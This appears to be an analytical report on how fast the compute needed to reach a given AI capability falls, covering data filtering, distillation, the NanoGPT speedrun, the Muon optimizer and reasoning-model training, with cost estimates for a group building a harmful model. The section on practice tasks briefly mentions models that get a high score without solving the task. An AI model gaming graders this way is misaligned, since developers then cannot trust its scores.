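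Scores dipped with the GPT-NeoX recipe and with a dataset called the Pile, and a dip makes the next year's gain look larger than it was. On a steady trend of 1.51x a year, a dataset half as efficient as the trend predicts would appear as a loss in its own year, and the next dataset, if back on trend, would appear as a 3x gain. Developers would not have experienced that as a jump, because they could have kept using the older dataset in between. The Pile may not have been a step backwards for other purposes, because it contains many academic papers, legal documents and programs, which probably help little with easy multiple-choice questions.

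Benchmark noise has a similar effect. If tenfold compute adds five points to the score, an error of one point changes the estimated gain by a factor of 1.6, which is more than the average yearly gain from data. Patel and Han repeated some runs with different random seeds to reduce this error. Each dataset also combines several changes, such as a broader scrape, cleaner extraction of text from web pages and a new filter, so even a real threefold gain in one year might come from several smaller innovations.

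Figures that OpenAI released after the period of the experiment show a more abrupt change. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the loss of the company's models, before post-training, on a fixed set of text that none of them trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. We can't tell from the series whether better data caused the change, because it combines the effects of data, algorithms and larger training runs. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that the test set is small, that OpenAI changed its tokenizer during the series, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact.

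### Filtering and the size of the run

Patel and Han doubt that the gain from better data carries over to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a million times larger than the largest run in the experiment. A small model has little capacity, so training on poor text leaves less room for what it could learn from good text, but a large model may have room for both.

Filtering also reduces the supply of text. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens and a strict filter keeps a tenth of them. By the Chinchilla rule of thumb, a run of 10²³ FLOP needs about 0.6 trillion tokens, so the filtered text is enough. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 5.8 trillion tokens, so it would need almost six passes through the filtered text.

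Studies disagree about whether those repetitions do more harm than the filtering does good. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes training models on subsets of a dataset with more and more compute, then enlarging the subsets. It concludes that with enough compute "no filter can be the best filter", and cites earlier work in which returns diminished after about four passes over the same text. But *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German models, found that several passes over a small, high-quality subset consistently beat one pass over a larger and less filtered mixture. Performance was still improving after seven passes.

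The results conflict less than they seem to, because the German study covers only the model sizes and budgets its team tried, while the other conclusion applies when compute is plentiful compared with text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) takes a position in between, recommending filters that remove bad text from a large collection but advising against keeping only a tiny set of the best. On this evidence, the gain from strict filtering shrinks as compute grows.

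The gain from having more text, by contrast, grows with the size of the training run. OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens were just about enough for a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the experiment barely measures the advantage of a larger dataset. At 10²¹ FLOP, the Chinchilla ratio would require more than six passes over OpenWebText. Larger datasets from later years would then have an advantage even if their text were no better.

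Patel and Han add that leading developers train their models on up to 100 times more text than they would under the Chinchilla ratio, which makes strict filtering even less attractive. Good filters may remain more valuable to a small group that keeps to the ratio.

The experiment probably understates the value of model recipes at large scale too. Patel and Han argue that much architecture research has gone into making large runs possible at all, for instance by preventing adjustments to the weights from growing out of control. The GPT-2 recipe still works at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the comparison yields a finite gain, but at 10²⁵ FLOP the recipe might fail however much compute a developer used.

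### Better text or better use of text?

Earlier in 2026, Hans Gundlach, who led the MIT experiments on LSTMs and Transformers, had questioned Millidge's thesis in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. Gundlach looked at Andrej Karpathy's attempts to match GPT-2 with newer data. By Karpathy's account, the largest GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens. Karpathy matched its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Matching the smallest GPT-2 took fewer than 10 billion tokens, about a tenth of the original amount.

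Gundlach doubts that better text explains all of this. OpenAI trained GPT-2 by going through a small dataset perhaps ten times or more, probably with a poor ratio of data to model size. With more text of the same quality and the right ratio, it could have trained the model far more cheaply. Gundlach guesses that better quality alone, at a fixed dataset size, gave a 2x to 4x gain, and that better quality and better use of the data together gave about 10x or more at some scales.

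This argument is weaker against Patel and Han's result. By the Chinchilla ratio, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only 6 or 7 billion tokens, so a model trained on OpenWebText would have had little need to repeat any of it. Wasteful repetition therefore probably explains little of the 12.0x.

The choice of benchmarks may explain more. Gundlach warns that FineWeb-Edu might simply resemble HellaSwag more closely than GPT-2's data did. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes likewise expects better data to improve benchmark scores and applications but probably not perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Research cited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that filtering with a quality classifier could improve benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. UltraFineWeb's makers chose text for its predicted effect on performance, so some of the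 12.0x may come from a closer match to the benchmarks.

Byrnes tentatively attributes 8x of the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 to better data. That is close to Gundlach's 10x and Patel and Han's 12.0x, but all three estimates compare pages linked from Reddit with carefully selected text and rely on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Savings measured on school science questions or on loss may not carry over to a dangerous capability. Data chosen for one narrow skill might save more than 12x on that skill.

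### Learning from another model

Developers can save much more by using an existing model. In ordinary training, each example shows the model only which token came next. In distillation, a trained model (the teacher) supplies a probability for every possible next token, and a new model (the student) learns to match those probabilities. The student gets more information from each token because it also learns which alternatives were plausible.

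In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) used this method on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They trained the student to predict text, to match BERT's probabilities and to align its internal signals with BERT's. The student was 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, and kept 97% of its ability on language tasks. Epoch AI estimates that training the student took 3% of the compute that BERT had needed.

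That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher model, BERT. A group that had to train BERT first would use 103% of BERT's compute to get a slightly weaker model. Distillation therefore saves no compute for the first group to reach a capability from scratch.

A developer can also train on synthetic data, which is material written by a model, such as worked solutions or exam questions. If a stronger model writes it, the effect is much like distillation, but the developer needs only the text, not the probabilities. Patel argued in *The sample efficiency black hole*, which predates the experiment, that this helps explain why developers of open models stay within months of the leaders. They can collect outputs from a model that a company offers to the public, but they can't copy its hidden training settings that way.

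A group that trains from scratch in the strict sense has to do without such outputs, but filtered web text is harder to classify. *Repetition over Diversity* recommends filters that rely on "strong annotator models", where an existing model grades pages and its grades determine which ones to keep. Even if people wrote every page, the selection depends on another model's outputs, so training on such a dataset is not training from scratch under the strict definition. In practice the distinction matters little once somebody has published the dataset, because no model owner can then stop a group from using a copy.

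The leading developers also buy data that they do not publish. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it from large AI developers. These companies hire experts to write questions, sample answers and explanations of their reasoning. This material can reduce the compute needed for a capability, but it adds to the cost of the project and stays with the developer that paid for it. The compute needed for a capability could therefore fall much faster for the leading developers than for a group that has only public text.

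## Retraining GPT-2: a public record of many small improvements

GPT-2 is far too weak to be dangerous, but its training cost has the most complete public history of any language model's. Programmers keep finding cheaper ways to match its performance, and since 2024 a contest has logged the improvements one at a time. The log shows how large each gain was, which can't be learned from a trend fitted to published models.

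### Three prices for one capability

Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2 in 2024 and again in 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* covers the first replication, and Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's account of the second.

| Year | Training time | Rent per hour | Cost | Test of equal ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 hours | $256 | $43,000 | The original model |
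| 2024 | 24 hours | $28 | $672 | HellaSwag |
| 2026 | 3.04 hours | $24 | $73 | CORE, a combined score on 22 tests |

The arithmetic is correct. For 2019, Karpathy multiplied 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips by 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour, though OpenAI may not have paid that price. The $73 figure implies a rent of $24 an hour for a machine with eight H100 chips. At that rent, the 2024 run would have cost $576, so training time fell by a factor of eight between the two replications. Cheaper rent explains the rest of the ninefold fall in cost.

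The tests are less consistent. GPT-2 scored 0.2565 on CORE and the 2026 model, nanochat, scored 0.2585, so the first and last prices are for models of about the same ability. The 2024 model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag but might have scored lower on CORE.

The price has kept falling. A copy of nanochat's leaderboard on Mintlify lists a run of 2.76 hours, and a project description on GitLink gives two hours and $48. The price fell from $43,000 to $73 in seven years, which is about 600x, or 2.5x a year, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware.

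### What made GPT-2 600 times cheaper?

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes tentatively splits the 600x into four factors. Gundlach makes a similar calculation in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, but only up to the 2024 replication.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes, 2019–2026 | Gundlach, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 10x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | Not counted separately |
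| Optimizations (software and better use of chips) | 2.5x | 2.25x |
| Better data and better use of it | 8x | 3x |
| Product | 600x | 68x |

Byrnes took the hardware factor from Epoch AI's estimate that operations per dollar rise by 30% a year. The other three are rough guesses that bring the product to 600x, so they show only that such a split is plausible. Gundlach's last factor is the part of the fall in price that hardware and data don't explain, which he attributes to better use of the chips. He warns that the prices and the number of passes GPT-2 made over its text could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

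Much of the disagreement about hardware comes from the peak speed Gundlach used for the H100, 1,979 trillion operations a second, which is twice the figure used earlier for chips of this generation. The H100 reaches that speed only with 8-bit numbers or with matrices that contain many zeros, and the 2024 replication probably used neither. With the ordinary peak, the hardware improvement is 5.5x, close to Byrnes's 6x, and the remainder grows to about 4x.

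A remaining factor of 4 is plausible. At peak speed, the hardware rented for $43,000 in 2019 could have done 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. If GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy claims, its training took about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, or 11% of that peak. Karpathy's 2024 run, on at most 30 billion tokens, used up to 40% of its chips' peak capacity.

Better text probably explains little of the eightfold saving after 2024, because both replications used FineWeb-Edu. Karpathy credits many of the later improvements to the contest described below. Byrnes's 8x for data may therefore be too high and his 5x for learning algorithms too low. The total is less sensitive to the split. Byrnes's 5x and 8x multiply to a 40x fall in the compute needed over seven years, while 3x for data and 8x for everything since 2024 give 24x. These totals work out to 1.7x and 1.6x a year, well below the 3x to 6x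 estimated for training from scratch.

### A race to a fixed loss

Three prices are too few to show whether the cost fell gradually or in steps. The NanoGPT speedrun, which the programmer Keller Jordan runs, has a much more detailed record. Contestants train a language model on eight H100 chips until its loss on a held-out part of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, is at most 3.28. Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, took 45 minutes to reach that loss in May 2024.

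Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's public page, lists the rules. Contestants may change the network, the optimizer, the batch size and almost anything else, but not the stream of training text. Since results vary from run to run, contestants must repeat a run enough times to show statistically (*p* < 0.01) that its average loss meets the target before it counts as a new record.

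The record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025, and djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes cutting it to 81.2 seconds in May 2026. That is 33 times faster than the first entry, a gain of 5.8x a year. Gundlach puts progress at about 1.6x a year because he treats the first entry as a stand-in for the methods of 2019 and spreads a gain of roughly 30x over the seven years to 2026.

The lower figure is the better guide to how fast people come up with new ideas. Many of the winning techniques, such as rotary encoding, were already standard elsewhere, so the contestants were partly applying a backlog of known ideas. The 5.8x figure measures how fast people can apply that backlog once they compete. If better data adds another factor of 10 at this size, as Gundlach estimates with much less confidence, the total becomes 300x and the rate about 2.2x a year.

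Gundlach also asked two AI systems to estimate the training compute of each record. They estimated that almost all of the speed-up came from doing fewer operations, and that everything else contributed only about 1.1x. A simple check using token counts gives a similar result. The record run in early 2025 trained on 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for the first entry. It used 13.7 times less text and took 15 times less time, which leaves about 1.1x for all other causes.

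The 1.1x is a net figure. Three early records came mainly from engineering: spreading Muon's extra work across the chips, installing a newer version of the PyTorch software, and storing intermediate results in 16 bits. Together they contributed 1.33x, so other changes must have made each token slower to process. Gundlach adds that the first entry already ran on well-optimized software, and that engineering may have mattered more in earlier years.

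### How large were the steps?

Trendshift's *AI prompts* reproduces the log up to the 23rd record, in May 2025. Dividing each record time by the next, and allowing for two occasions when the organizers re-timed a record, gives the sizes of 22 improvements.

| Improvement over the previous record | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.1x | 13 | Newer PyTorch; a smaller batch size |
| 1.1x to 1.2x | 4 | Separate tables for reading and predicting tokens |
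| 1.2x to 1.4x | 2 | The optimizer Muon (1.26x); three changes, including extra skip connections (1.32x) |
| Over 1.4x | 3 | A tuned learning rate with rotary encoding (1.43x); a new form of attention (1.43x); four changes to the network and its starting weights (1.47x) |

The median improvement was 1.08x. The largest, which bundled four changes, equals only about four months of progress on a trend of 3x a year, so none comes close to being a jump. The sizes are very unequal, however, and the top five improvements account for almost 60% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

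Later steps were smaller still. About 58 further records up to May 2026 made training another 2.2 times faster, an average of 1.4% each. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks down the speedup over one stretch of 2025 into 16 changes, each saving between half a second and four seconds.

AI systems have also made small improvements to the record. *Aster* (2026) reports that the Aster system cut it from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, and that two earlier AI systems had improved it by 0.9% and 1.3%. A post on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) credits an AI system with a 3% cut in June 2026, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

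Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger effort on a separate track, where contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target. Two AI agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks and got the number down to 2,930, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry, by combining and tuning published ideas. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents failed to improve on the baseline. The search used about 14,000 chip-hours, which at $3 an hour would cost $42,000, almost as much as GPT-2 cost to train in 2019.

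Small improvements can still produce a sudden fall in cost if they come in quick succession. Between early October and 19 November 2024, ten separate records cut the best time from 31.4 minutes to 5.03. That is a 6.2-fold reduction in under seven weeks, more than a year's progress on either the 3x or the 6x trend.

The record on a second track, for a model with 350 million parameters, fell from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes in January 2025, a factor of 12 in a single entry. No single discovery caused the drop. Jordan had carried over the changes that had built up on the smaller track, so anyone who followed only the larger track would have seen them as one large step.

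### Gains inside a company

In his essay on DeepSeek, discussed earlier, Dario Amodei writes that AI companies frequently find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and "every once in a while" about 10x. The speedrun has many improvements of about 1.2x, but none reached 1.5x.

This may be partly because companies can change their data and the size of their models. Amodei also counts ways of running a model more efficiently on the hardware. Byrnes suggests that this kind of optimization could speed up an early, slapdash implementation by perhaps 20x. It would not make the target model 20 times cheaper for a group with good software, because that group's setup would already have been more efficient from the start.

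Nobody outside the companies can check how often the 10x gains occur. Byrnes reads Amodei's estimate of 4x a year as implying a total of at least 3,000x over seven years, even if progress used to be slower. The cost of training GPT-2 fell by only 600x over a similar period, and that includes the effect of cheaper hardware. The gap might be due to gains that grow with scale, since GPT-2 is tiny compared with the models that Amodei's company trains. It might also be due to the double counting that Byrnes suspects. If the trend is 3x a year, only the 10x gains would be jumps.

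### What the contest leaves out

The rules exclude most of the large gains found in earlier sections. The training text is fixed, so better data cannot help. The first entry was already a Transformer, so the log cannot show the gain from replacing LSTMs. The loss target also keeps the runs small. By the 6*ND* formula, training 124 million parameters on 0.73 billion tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, some 18 million times less than a 10²⁵ FLOP run. At that scale, correcting the ratio of data to model size saves little compute, and mixture-of-experts saves much less than in a large run. The lack of jumps in the log is therefore weak evidence about jumps in the cost of training a large model.

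Some of the tricks may also be useless elsewhere. Jordan concedes that methods that add structure to the network, such as a cap on its raw output scores, are unlikely to work at large scale. One contestant found that the program ran faster with 56 or 72 parameters of a certain kind than with 64, probably because of how the chips read memory.

The contest can also rule out methods that would help a larger model. djdumpling tried several optimizers that build up long-running averages, and all of them failed. They need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, and the whole run lasts about 1,450.

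Most of the gain carried over to larger models within GPT-2's range of sizes. The set of changes that improved the 350-million-parameter track by 12x had made the small track 15 times faster. An earlier test applied the methods of October 2024 to a 1.5-billion-parameter model and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233 instead of $576, a saving of 2.5x. Those methods had saved between 3.4x and 3.8x on the small track.

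### Does Muon keep its advantage in larger models?

Muon, the best-known product of the speedrun, has had many tests at larger scale. An optimizer starts from the gradient, which specifies how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. AdamW scales the adjustment of each weight separately. Muon instead treats the weights of a layer as one matrix. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, *G*, which mathematicians can factor as

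*G* = *U* × *S* × *V*ᵀ

*U* and *V* contain directions, and *S* contains the singular values, which measure how strong the update is in each direction. A few directions usually dominate. Muon replaces *G* with approximately *U* × *V*ᵀ, which makes the update about equally strong in every direction.

Exact factoring would be too slow, so Muon repeats a cheap series of matrix multiplications five times, after scaling *G* to a standard size. Each round turns a singular value *s* into

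3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵

A value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. Further rounds keep it roughly between 0.7 and 1.1, which is close enough to one in practice.

In the speedrun, Jordan found that Adam needed about 1.5 times as much text as Muon, and that Muon added under 2% to the running time. Estimates for larger models disagree. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) reports that Wen and colleagues compared ten optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the advantage of Muon and similar methods shrank from as much as 1.4x in small models to about 1.1x in the largest.

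In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a steady gain of nearly 1.4x in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They adjusted the learning rate and the weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) to suit each model's size. With the wrong adjustment, the gain quickly vanished as models grew. Poor settings may therefore explain some of the decline that others measured.

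Redesigning an optimizer may also recover part of its lost advantage. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again finds a gain of only about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 20–30% for MuonH, a variant that fixes the overall size of weight matrices. At 8 billion parameters, MuonH's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although both runs used hand-picked settings.

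More favourable estimates put the gain at about 2x. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimizer reached any given loss with 48–52% of AdamW's compute, and that the saving grew slightly with model size. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites another twofold estimate at larger scale and notes that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon. Their choice suggests that Muon works in very large models, but does not show how much compute it saved.

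Settings chosen at small scale can fail in such models. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* finds that the singular values in some late layers shrink almost in proportion to model size. Each round multiplies a very small value by at most 3.44, so five rounds multiply it by less than 500, which is too little to bring a value below about 0.0014 near one. A large model therefore needs more rounds or better coefficients. DeepSeek-V4 uses ten rounds.

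Saving compute may not save time either. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison on equal data, but AdamW trained the small language models faster because the standard version of Muon took up over half the training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a similar problem in image models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But Muon has an advantage when developers spread a run over many chips, because it tolerates the larger batches this requires. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that AdamW became unstable and gave diminishing returns as batches grew.

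Compared with a trend of 3x a year, Muon is not a jump by any of these estimates. Its benefit may also disappear after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW performed better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. A group that planned to fine-tune its model for a harmful task might therefore gain nothing from Muon's lower loss.

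## Training models to reason: a new stage of training that moved part of the cost to use

The NanoGPT speedrun ends once a model predicts text well enough. Commercial developers continue training after that point, and since late 2024 much of the progress on hard problems has come from a later stage called reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first of these "reasoning models", and DeepSeek published a detailed method for training them in January 2025.

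### How the training works

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes two models, R1-Zero and R1, both built on the base version of DeepSeek-V3. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded an answer if the final result was correct and the text followed a required format. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

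advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training raises the probability of text with a positive advantage and lowers it for text with a negative advantage, within limits that keep each change small.

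R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Its answers grew longer during training and contained more checking and backtracking, although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples to imitate. Accuracy rose sharply around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

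R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 sample answers between two rounds of reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero learned from its own attempts, so this stage, unlike distillation, does not require a stronger model. A group that trains its own base model could add this stage and still be training from scratch.

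However, the base model has to be good enough to get some answers right. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%, and nearly all the computing is wasted. Epoch AI's survey of software progress suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. The gain therefore depends so strongly on scale that a small experiment could have shown none at all.

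### Ho and Berg's tenfold estimate

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) estimated o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute.

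Small differences in score can change the result a lot. Suppose ten times as much compute raises the score from 50% to 73%. On a standard S-shaped curve, the next tenfold increase raises it only to 88%. Compared with a model that scores 50%, a reasoning model that scores 73% then has a gain of 10x, and one that scores 88% has a gain of 100x.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1's gain was about 9x. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for two mathematics benchmarks, MATH level 5 and a mock version of AIME, and for other OpenAI models. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and got estimates from 1x to 100x with a central value of around 10x, broadly in line with the OpenAI results.

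The Claude comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. If Anthropic made other improvements too, the estimated gain from reasoning is too high. The fitted curve causes an error in the other direction. Later GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute and makes the estimated gain too low.

The gain also varied by task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its longest setting, it was four times as large on mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, while most of the others improved by more than five percentage points. Reasoning models were hardly better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect that the difference is partly in how easily a program can check the answers. DeepSeek's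 results follow a similar pattern:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions on format) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The finished V3 had already learned some reasoning from an earlier R1 model, so the table probably understates the effect.

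Scores on a wider range of tests allow a rough check of the tenfold figure. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues rated GPT-4o at 1.77 on their combined scale and o1 at 2.28. With their average value of 0.168 for the effect of compute, the difference corresponds to a gain of e^(0.51/0.168), or about 21x. The same calculation gives about 4x for the two Claude models. Both results are highly uncertain because the 0.168 is, but they fall on either side of 10x.

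A 10x gain equals about 25 months of progress on a trend of 3x a year and 15 months at 6x, so it is a jump on either trend. On a trend of 10x a year, it equals exactly one year, so it narrowly misses counting as a jump. Ho and Berg estimate that reasoning training takes under 20% as much compute as the earlier training for these models. If it takes the full 20%, the net gain is 8.3x.

### A jump, a steeper slope or both?

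A gain of this size should be visible in the combined record of many models, but it may look small there. By the same conversion, a 10x gain is worth 0.39 units of capability. The most capable models improved by an average of 0.55 units a year, partly because they used increasing amounts of compute, so the gain equals only about eight months of their progress. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underpredicted capability over the following year. Every model that set a new record after the cut-off was a reasoning model. They chose that date because reasoning models were about to appear, so the result is a demonstration rather than an independent test.

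The April 2024 acceleration mentioned earlier came about five months before o1. Reasoning models can't have caused a change that early, but the estimated date is uncertain. If the two fitted lines have to meet, a sudden rise later in the year could make the best-fitting bend fall too early.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight kinds of curve, fitted to data on earlier models, predict the capabilities of later ones. Progress accelerated on three of the four measures of capability: Epoch AI's own index of many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, and the length of task that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. On these three, separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast, which suggests both a jump in capability and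 faster progress afterwards. However, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the data do not rule out a gradual speed-up.

The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers have not targeted in reinforcement learning. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically.

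A steeper slope in capability doesn't mean that the cost of a fixed capability is falling faster, since developers were also spending more on the new stage. Epoch AI noted in *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) that compute for reasoning training had grown about tenfold in the few months between o1 and its successor o3. That rate was possible only while this stage was a small part of the total. Epoch AI expected growth to slow to the roughly 4x a year of training compute in general once the stage matched the largest training runs. Some of the steeper slope may therefore come from a temporary rise in spending, and only the part that comes from better methods brings the affordability date closer.

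### What it costs to start from nothing

DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning and the related steps took 147,000 hours on H800 chips. *DeepSeek-R1* prices them at $2 an hour:

| Step | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 is less than a third of an earlier outside estimate of about $1 million by Ege Erdil, which Epoch AI cites in *The promise of reasoning models*. The $294,000 excludes trials on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. More importantly, it excludes the cost of the base model, DeepSeek-V3, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts at about $6 million. Training the reasoning model from scratch therefore cost about twenty times as much as the $294,000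 figure.

The model also needs problems to practise on. R1-Zero trained on about 208,000 different questions, calculated from the number of steps and the 1.6 passes over the data. DeepSeek took its mathematics questions from existing competitions, which cost little. New tasks are much more expensive. *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026) reports prices collected from people in the industry. An environment is the setting in which a model practises, such as a copy of a website or a software project, and each task in it has a grader that scores the attempt. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000.

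At $200 each, R1-Zero's questions would have cost over $40 million. A small group with a narrow goal might manage with far fewer. If it needed 1,000 new tasks, a project like DeepSeek's would cost roughly:

| Part | Cost |
|---|---|
| Base model | $5.6 million |
| Reinforcement learning and related steps | $0.3 million |
| 1,000 practice tasks | $0.2 million to $2 million |
| Total | $6.1 million to $7.9 million |

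The total excludes salaries, failed runs and any environments the tasks require. It also assumes that the graders work and that the tasks are the right difficulty. Models often find ways to get a high score without solving the task, and according to Barber and Denain, builders need many rounds of revision to prevent this. Several of their interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves in at least 2–3% of attempts, for the reason given earlier.

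Longer tasks also require more computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* calculates that 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, cost $480 per task. Using the task five times brings this to $2,400. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if buyers think expensive tasks are worth the money. It says the R1 run used 64 attempts, but DeepSeek reports 16, which would give $120 per use. Even at $120 per use, 1,000 long tasks would cost $120,000 for each training run, a substantial sum next to R1's $294,000.

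This stage would be more useful for dangerous capabilities whose results a program can check. Software can test whether a cyberattack on a practice system succeeded, but confirming that a biological design works requires laboratory experiments. The tenfold gain may therefore apply better to a target model for cyberattacks than to one for biological weapons, although better general reasoning could help with both.

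Pretraining is still the largest cost, so improving it reduces the total most. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta rebuilt its architecture, optimization and data selection over nine months for its new model, Muse Spark. Meta claimed that these new methods reach the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Outsiders cannot check the claim, and Llama 4 Maverick, like Llama 3.1 405B, may have been an inefficient model to compare with.

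### Paying at use instead of in training

Reasoning models perform better partly because they write much longer answers. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME with one answer per question and 86.7% when DeepSeek used the most common of 16 answers. The second score required no further training, but each question took 16 times as much computing. An estimate of what a capability costs therefore now has to include the cost of running the model as well as the cost of training it.

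Ho and Berg attributed about half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to training and half to longer reasoning. Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that this gives training too much credit, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended reasoning switched off. (Inference is the computation a model does when someone uses it.) Ord drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the line at its own length. He counted that gap as the effect of training and the rest of the gain as the effect of longer answers.

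| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as before, and so about 30 times as expensive. But the effects of training and length are hard to separate, because training taught the model to make good use of long answers. Someone with only the old model could not have gained the extra 28 points just by letting it write more.

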